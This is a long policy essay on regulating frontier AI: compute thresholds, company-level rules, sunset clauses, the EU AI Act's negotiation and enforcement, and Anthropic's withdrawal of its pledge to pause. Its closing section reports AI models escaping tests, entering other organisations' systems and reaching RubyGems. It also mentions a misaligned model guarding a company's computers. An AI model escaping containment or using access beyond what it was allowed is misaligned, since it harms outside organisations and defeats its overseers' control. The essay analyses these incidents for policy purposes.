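Parameters are mostly the model's weights. The active ones are those the model uses for a given piece of text, which in some large models are only a fraction of the total. Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model.

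Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which just exceeds New York's threshold. Training it on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A developer could therefore avoid the threshold by leaving out 6 percent of the data, which would probably make little difference to the model.

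The European Commission (2025) describes this method in its guidelines, along with a hardware-based one that uses the number of chips, how long they ran and their speed. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example of each. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, consistent with the formula. Another took 370,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours, or 6.5 × 10^23 operations, which implies about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second per chip.

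Deciding which operations to count is harder than calculating the total. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). European law counts both fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it in Europe if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The hypothetical firm that used 10^23 operations to adapt an open model would be far below that share.

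In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) list harder cases. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, do the lost operations count? If a model keeps learning after release, does everything it computes for customers count as training? If a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, should the law cover a new model that uses this design but is below the threshold? Legislators could answer all these questions, but states might answer them differently, and then a developer would have extra duties for a model in one state but not in another.

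Outsiders can only roughly check how much compute was used to train a model. When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. In trials on models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

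### How many models exceed the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It thought another 22 were probably below that level but couldn't rule them out.

Forecasters expected these numbers to grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in roughly the historical proportions. They forecast 90 percent intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81) by the end of 2028. The number of models a law would cover could differ from these counts, since Europe wouldn't regulate a model sold only in China but might regulate companies that modify existing models.

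Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms. So far even the low scenario looks a little high. It implied about 10 models by 2027, while CSIS counted only three in May 2026, though that count is probably too low. The supply of chips has kept growing, however, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months.

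Legislators can keep the number of covered models steady by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This is convenient for a small agency, but a developer couldn't be certain whether the rule would cover its next model, because that would depend on the size of its rivals' training runs. A model could also stop being covered because someone else had trained a bigger one, even though it was as dangerous as before.

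### How a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less training compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will take about 2.8 × 10^24. A model with that capability could fall below even the European threshold of 10^25 after about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one.

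Companies also keep training larger models, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2025, described 10^26 FLOP as above the frontier. But xAI had released Grok-3 the month before, and Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

A model can also become more capable after training if it does more computing each time it answers a question. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that led Ball to change his mind about regulation, works this way. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the effect with a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but might take 10^24 if it reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the European, American and British thresholds Ansari surveyed counts the computing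 a model does when it answers. Somebody has to pay for this extra computing with every use. An amateur may not be able to afford it, but a company that uses its own chips to automate AI research can.

A developer can also copy many of a large model's abilities into a smaller one by training the small model on the large one's answers, a technique called distillation. European rules add the original model's training compute to the smaller model's count, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That should work when one company makes both models, but a rival that buys the answers through a public service may not know the original's training compute and has good reason not to admit which model it copied.

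Small models can be surprisingly capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models probably took less than 10^25 operations to train. A company could run hundreds of them together, and none would exceed the threshold under a law that counted each model's training separately.

### A filter and a test

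Because of these problems, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers who may need more scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that a compute figure should not determine whether a company may go ahead with something dangerous. A law could instead require tests of every model above 10^26 and base the costly duties on the results. Advocates would get an early check on large models, and a developer whose large model proved harmless would pay only for the tests.

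Some supporters of a pause would instead ban training above the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which limit the compute anyone may use to train a model. The proposed limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand, with one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 to train, so the first two proposals would forbid anyone to train it again. The other two would allow a training run twice the size of Grok-3's.

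Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad tests of general ability to decide when to lower their limit of 10^25. They admit that this approach needs a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

If capability tests trigger legal duties, companies also have a reason not to look for bad results, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. A compute threshold partly solves this, because the law can require the tests for every model above it. But the threshold doesn't cover small models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would put each system in the highest tier that any of several measures indicates, including its abilities and how independently it acts. Compute could then only raise a system's tier, so a small model could still be placed in a strict tier because of its abilities.

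The EU's AI Act uses both capabilities and training compute to define its upper tier. The tier covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has such capabilities, but the developer may contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and says that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This is more flexible than a compute threshold alone, but it leaves developers below 10^25 less certain about their duties.

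### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than each model. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

They compare AI companies to banks rather than drugmakers. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But they supervise the whole bank, because a failure in one internal process can make a safe product risky overnight. Similarly, many of an AI company's risks don't come from any one model. For example, the company might let a foreign state steal a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or use a misaligned model to guard its own computers.

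This approach also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models and combine them with other software, and requiring a full report on every change would be absurd. A company could instead report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, including unreleased ones, and make an extra report before a decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

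The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to divide the research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law. They count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so an attempt would be easy to notice. It may be harder to stop a company from labelling some of its research as product maintenance.

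Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of thresholds based on the developer. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, has produced an influential model, and some leading American laboratories are also small by conventional measures such as headcount. A general test of company size could miss them while covering a huge manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude the manufacturer but still miss a capable developer that spends little.

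Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, and say they have no very good answer to that problem. They still think the largest companies would need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. A legislature could also combine the two approaches by supervising a whole company once it had trained a single model with more than 10^26 operations. This would cover a start-up that spent less than $1 billion, provided it used that much compute.

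A spending threshold is attractive as a compromise because it answers some objections from each side. It spares small companies, which pleases people worried about competition, and it can also cover models that a laboratory keeps in-house, a concern for people worried about automated research. But it settles only which companies are covered. The parties would still have to choose what the law requires of those companies, such as publishing a safety plan every year or accepting government inspectors on site.

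### One number, two forecasts

Suppose two legislators had agreed in April 2025 on a threshold of 10^26. Kumar and Manning reported that about two publicly available models exceeded it at the time, and their median forecast was 81 by the end of 2028. The legislator who wants little regulation could tell voters that the law affects hardly anyone, while the one who wants a lot could say that it will soon affect dozens of models. Both could say this honestly, and they might even believe the same forecast, but the first cares more about the law's first year or hopes to weaken the law before it covers more models.

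Legislators can also agree on a threshold while disagreeing about its purpose. One who wants to regulate the few leading developers will need to raise it as training runs grow, while one who wants to regulate a particular dangerous capability will need to lower it as algorithms improve. If both start at 10^26 and the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.6 each year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, the first will want a threshold of 10^26 × 4.6^2, or 2.1 × 10^27, after two years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the second will want 1.1 × 10^25 by then, which is lower by a factor of about 190.

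The drafters could write the threshold's purpose next to the number, so that whoever has the power to change it knows whether to raise or lower it. But the legislators may have agreed on 10^26 operations only because nobody asked them what the threshold was for. If they leave the purpose out, the dispute over it will return when the threshold is first revised.

### When the duties begin

A law can also take effect in stages. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the duties of general-purpose model developers began only on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to the Commission, its AI Office used the year in between to collect information from developers and discuss with them how to assess and reduce risks. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according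 to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Companies and regulators need some of the time before duties begin. A developer has to write procedures and hire people to follow them, and an agency that starts enforcing before it has any engineers will make bad decisions. But opponents can use the same months to get the duties postponed or weakened, as happened with other parts of the AI Act, and supporters can use them to ask for stronger duties. Both sides may accept a distant date because each expects to be in a better position by then. Yildiz's bargainers are optimistic in the same way, but here the law has already passed. If the parties can't agree on a change, the duties begin on the date in the text, so whoever wants to alter them has to win another vote.

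A delay can also make the law broader. In Epoch AI's median forecast, about 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. Postponing a law with that threshold from 2026 to 2027 would give developers a year without duties, but the law would cover about three times as many models when it took effect. A developer mainly worried about the burden on smaller competitors or on its own lesser models might do better to accept the earlier date and ask for a higher threshold.

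An exemption for existing models gives companies a reason to release new ones before the deadline, perhaps with less testing. The European exemption lasts only two years, and many of the older commercial models will probably be out of use by the time it ends, though people can keep running open models indefinitely.

Legislators can instead tie the start of the duties to an event, for example 90 days after an agency publishes its tests. Developers would then know what the tests require before the duties begin. But the duties would never begin if the agency didn't finish the tests, and opponents who couldn't defeat the law could try to delay it by cutting the agency's budget. A fixed latest start date would prevent an indefinite delay, but developers might then have to comply before the agency had published the tests.

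## Writing the rules for expiry, review and withdrawal

Drafters can decide in advance how the duties may change or end after they take effect. They can give the law an end date (a sunset clause), require regular reviews, let an agency amend a figure such as a compute threshold, or include a change that takes effect automatically.

| Clause | Who can act | Who can block | What applies if nobody acts |
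|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature, by renewing the law | Anyone who can stop an ordinary bill | The law ends, and any rules it displaced can apply again |
| Mandatory review | The reviewing body, by recommending a change | The legislature, by ignoring the recommendation | The law stays as it is |
| Delegated power to amend | An agency, by issuing a new figure | Usually the legislature or a court | The old figure stays |
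| Automatic change | Nobody needs to | The legislature, by passing a new law in time | The duties tighten or loosen on schedule |

The last column gives each clause's reversion point, which is what happens if legislators do nothing. Legislators leave most laws alone in any given year, so the reversion point is often what takes effect.

A legislature can repeal a law whenever it likes, but repeal takes votes and effort, and most laws stay in force. Members of both parties understood this when Congress passed the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001. They put an expiry date on many of the new surveillance powers so that supporters would have to win the argument again. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that a significant part of Congress's work consists of statutes that end unless it reauthorises them.

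### A three-year law on audits and state rules

The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models (preemption). Both parts would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Splitting a package makes it easier for its parts to end up with different expiry dates.

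Suppose that, compared with their positions before the law, developers gain 10 points a year from preemption and lose 4 from the audits, while safety advocates gain 6 from the audits and lose 5 from preemption.

| After three years | Developers | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Congress renews both parts | +6 | +1 |
| Both parts expire | 0 | 0 |
| Only the audits expire | +10 | −5 |
| Only preemption expires | −4 | +6 |

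If the audits and preemption expire together, each side does better by renewing them. If only the audits expire, developers get 10 points by blocking renewal and 6 by allowing it. Advocates could still win renewal by offering developers something worth more than 4 points, but that would be a second concession for the same audits. If only preemption expires, developers have to make the second concession.

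A renewal is easy to block because it has to pass the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and then the president has to sign it. Developers need only one of the three on their side. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, a 2015 law review article, presents a model in which renewal depends on whether certain key players find the underlying permanent policy acceptable, not on the temporary policy itself. The audits could therefore work well and still end because one of those players was content with preemption alone.

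A shared expiry date doesn't guarantee renewal either. The advocates gain only 1 point from the package. If they came to believe that the states would now pass much stronger laws, their loss from preemption might rise from 5 points to 7, and they would rather let the whole package lapse. A later Congress could also renew preemption without the audits, since no Congress can bind the next. The drafters can make that harder by having federal law displace state rules only while the audits are in force. Preemption would then also end if a court struck down the audits.

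If the whole federal law lapsed, California's SB 53 would probably apply again. SB 53 says it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so preemption would suspend it without repealing it. Less of the federal system would remain. The Cato Institute notes that the three-year limit in the June draft also covers the federal centre that would license and oversee the auditors, and worries that Congress would build a large system only to dismantle it.

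The audits would begin a year after passage and take place twice a year. If Congress took up renewal six months before the deadline, it would have at most four rounds of audits to judge by. A firm that wanted to become an auditor could count on only two years of business, which might not be enough to justify hiring staff.

### Whether legislators learn anything before the deadline

Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, although expiry dates are usually defended on the grounds that legislators will know more by then and can correct their mistakes. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes a different benefit, which is leverage over the executive branch. Many state boards and agencies expire unless the legislature renews them, so legislators have a credible threat to use when they want to influence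 an agency's agenda.

That is bargaining more than learning, though the two can go together. A lobby that wants a renewal has a reason to reveal information it would otherwise withhold. Developers who wanted to keep preemption, for example, might have to show what the audits cost them. But an expiry date also gives both sides a deadline to hold out for, like the trial date in Vasserman and Yildiz's model, so serious offers may come only in the final weeks.

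How much legislators learn from a temporary law depends on its subject. Ginsburg et al. discuss a temporary smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois, where residents could find out within months whether they liked smoke-free bars. Congress would learn almost nothing about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe from three years without one. Suppose one legislator puts the chance at 1 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent. The first would then see a 97.0 percent chance of three years without a catastrophe, and the second a 99.7 percent chance. A colleague who initially found the two estimates equally plausible would, after three such years, still give the higher one a 49.3 percent chance of being right.

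Congress could learn much more about what the audits cost, what the auditors found and how often a model nearly escaped. The drafters should list this evidence in the law and assign someone to collect it from the first day.

Ginsburg and his colleagues name two other drawbacks of temporary laws. People may have to pay to adapt twice, once when the law begins and again when it ends, and the law may be of lower quality.

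### Who can change a compute threshold

Compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve and training runs grow. The European Union and California both planned for this, but only the EU authorized an official to change the threshold.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Under the procedure in *Article 97*, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts a new figure, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either can object within three months, or extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law. Under the EU treaties, an objection requires a majority of all the Parliament's members or a qualified majority in the Council.

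The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power over the threshold at any time, although any figure already in force would remain. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from August 1, 2024, and then for another five unless either of them opposes the extension. A figure the Commission proposes likewise takes effect if neither objects. If the Commission does nothing, the old threshold stays, and it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026.

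The Act mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which can be a reason to raise it. The Commission can move the threshold in either direction, so developers have as much reason to lobby it as safety advocates do.

California's officials can only advise legislators on updating the state's rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a developer could tell in advance that the law covered it and whether outsiders could check. It must also follow federal definitions where they fit the law's purposes. If legislators don't act on the recommendations, the thresholds of 10^26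 operations and $500 million in revenue could stay in place indefinitely, because the law has no expiry date.

An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced this power with the yearly report to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* credits the report with making the definitions somewhat adaptable. This seems generous, since legislators could always have amended the definitions with an ordinary bill, though the report does at least make them look at the question once a year.

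Suppose officials in Brussels and Sacramento both decided in January 2027 to lower their thresholds. If the Commission adopted a new figure at once, it could apply by April, or by July if the Parliament or the Council took the extra three months. California would need a new law. SB 53 became law in late September and took effect in January, so a new law on the same timetable would take effect in January 2028.

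### Changes that need no vote

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow those instead. If the federal rules no longer meet that standard, the office "shall" revoke the designation, and the developer has to follow California's rules again. This tightening is nearly automatic, because an official still has to act but has no choice about it. If Congress passed a three-year reporting law that left state rules in place, this clause would already provide for its expiry.

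A fully automatic clause might increase audits from one a year to two on a fixed date. It suits advocates who expect a future agency to be timid, because opponents would have to pass a new law to stop the change. A clause that loosens the rules is harder to write. If the number of audits fell after two years without a serious incident, developers, who report their own incidents, would have a reason not to look for them. It would be better to require two years of clean audits before reducing the number.

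Legislators sometimes write an automatic change that nobody wants into a law, hoping it will force a deal. In 2011 Congress scheduled broad spending cuts that would take effect if a bipartisan committee failed to agree on a budget plan. The committee failed, and the cuts began in 2013. The parties to a three-year AI law could likewise let it lapse even though both would be worse off.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

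A company that sets its own conditions for a pause can rewrite them without anyone else's consent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example. The first version, published in September 2023, set safety levels that required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures.

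*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception to the pledge. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The company could therefore have escaped the pause in roughly the circumstances where pausing would have put it at the greatest disadvantage.

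Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, removed the pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It moved some stronger ones, such as security good enough to keep a foreign state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It added a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report on its overall risks every three to six months.

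The new version also changes the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals had nothing similar, but it now starts from weaker ones and will add more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If every company waits for the others, none of them will add safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) said the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone, and that the federal government had moved slowly on AI safety. It also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Legislators who write a conditional pause will have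 the same difficulty, and should decide beforehand what applies when a test result is unclear. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases.

Critics objected mostly to the broken promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the earlier commitment to pause as implied, but a reader commenting on his post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also treats the change as a matter of trust. Firstpost quotes the company as saying that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", which supports the critics.

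Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That is a reasonable defence of the new version, but it also means anyone who tolerated Anthropic's fast development because of the pledge got very little in return. Anthropic announced delays in November 2026, after it had dropped the pledge, so a company may pause without one.

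By dropping its pause, Anthropic moved closer to other laboratories, whose pause terms were already loose. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, before version 3.0 appeared. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who would decide or who could veto the decision. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

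SB 53 now makes these policies partly enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties, which shows that a company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the text a court would enforce. A legislature could require companies to give notice before they withdraw a safety commitment, just as a country leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has to give three months' notice and state its reasons. Three months would give regulators and customers time to object while the developer's old safeguards were still in force.

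## How the European Union negotiated its two tiers

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these devices, including a compute threshold that officials can amend and duties that begin in stages. Negotiators reached a compromise on its rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, a few weeks after France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace those rules with codes of conduct.

### Parliament against three governments

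The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use. A company selling software that screens job applicants would have had strict duties, but the developer of the underlying model would have had almost none. In June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position with rules for foundation models, its term for the large models on which other companies build products. The law firm White & Case traces the regulation of these models to that text. Parliament wanted every developer, large or small, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

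Parliament then had to agree on a text with the national governments in the Council. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed graduated rules, with stricter duties for more powerful models. The talks made progress until November, when Germany, France and Italy turned against binding rules under pressure from their own AI companies, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The best known were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Members of Parliament walked out of one meeting after governments asked to exempt foundation models from the law, according to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*.

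The three governments called their alternative "mandatory self-regulation", as Euractiv (2023) reported. Developers could choose whether to sign a code of conduct. Signing would bind them, but they would face no sanctions at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. They would publish technical data sheets describing the model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. Legislators would regulate AI systems and their uses instead of models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

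The governments had a reasonable point, since the same model can write poems or help plan a cyberattack, and the harm depends heavily on who uses it. But a business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can't retrain that model and may not know everything it can do. The paper also offered little protection against a catastrophe, because a developer could publish an accurate data sheet about a dangerous model and still release it.

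### The bargain of December 2023

The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. At the end of November, Spain was still revising its own version without the three governments' support, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The negotiators met on December 6 and provisionally settled the rules for models within 22 hours. They agreed on the whole Act on December 8, after 36 hours of talks by Infosecurity Magazine's count.

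It isn't obvious who won. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the approach to models as close to the Commission's middle text, while Agence Europe's report on the final agreement concludes that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Parliament did win the argument over whether the law should bind model developers. But the tiers, which Bird & Bird's *EU reaches deal on the AI Act* counts among the new items from the last stage of the talks, freed most developers from the risk duties that Parliament had wanted for all of them.

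| Party | What it wanted | What it gave up | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Binding risk duties for every foundation model | Those duties for models below the top tier | A binding law with fines, and risk duties for the most capable models |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first | The exemption of models from the law | Light duties for most developers, and a voluntary code as one way to comply |
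| Spain and the Commission | Duties that rise with a model's power, and a deal before Spain's presidency ended | Some of the strictness of Spain's text | Two tiers |

The threshold of 10^25 operations made this trade easier. GPT-4 was already above it by Epoch AI's estimate, so the strictest duties would fall on the leading American developers. The models that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had released by then were probably below the threshold.

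The three governments also got something close to the period without sanctions they had wanted, because the Commission couldn't enforce the duties in their first year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during that year.

### What the articles require

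Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

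In the Act, systemic risk means a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must also:

- test it, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
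- protect the model and the computers it runs on

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this upper tier. Under Article 52, a developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. For example, the developer might have used most of the compute to train the model on translation, leaving it far behind the frontier at everything else. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model stays in the upper tier.

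If the Commission puts a model that is below the threshold into the upper tier, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. In both cases the developer has the burden of proof.

### The questions left to a code of practice

The articles do not specify which tests are good enough, whether outsiders must run them, or how much risk is acceptable after the developer has reduced it. Negotiators left these questions to a code of practice that explains how to comply with the law. Article 56 required the code to be ready by May 2, 2025. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of a law.

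Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, and the AI Office collected comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text followed on July 10, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began.

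The list of risks changed during drafting. The first draft included automated AI research, which Amodei and the AI Futures Project now want to slow down, as a separate systemic risk. In the final code, it is one of many capabilities that a developer has to consider when it looks for other risks. The experts kept most of the catastrophic risks on the compulsory list, so developers in the upper tier must always assess loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The March draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, and civil rights groups objected.

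The March draft would have required independent outsiders to assess a model's systemic risks before release, while the final code requires them only to test the model. A company can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

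Legislators asked experts to settle how much risk was acceptable, but the experts set no maximum and left most of the decision to the companies. Each company writes its own safety framework, defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable. The AI Office can then examine the company's reasoning.

### Who signed

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in other ways. For those who do sign, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code, which should mean less paperwork.

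By August 1, 2025, 26 companies had signed the Commission's AI code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic is also on the Commission's list, as are Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose interests the French and German governments had tried to protect less than two years earlier.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek hadn't signed as of January 2026 either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists it separately, and it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. xAI, at least, found the rules on catastrophic risk easier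 to accept than the rules on training data.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict or recall them, and fine developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The percentage is the larger amount for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

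The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. More than 30 other companies had to account for missing summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

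The break-in at Hugging Face had happened a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They also volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, Constantin (2026) reports from Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

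On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right, a duty to report incidents can't give regulators the full picture, even if companies are honest.

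OpenAI also failed to formally report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission confirmed this to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

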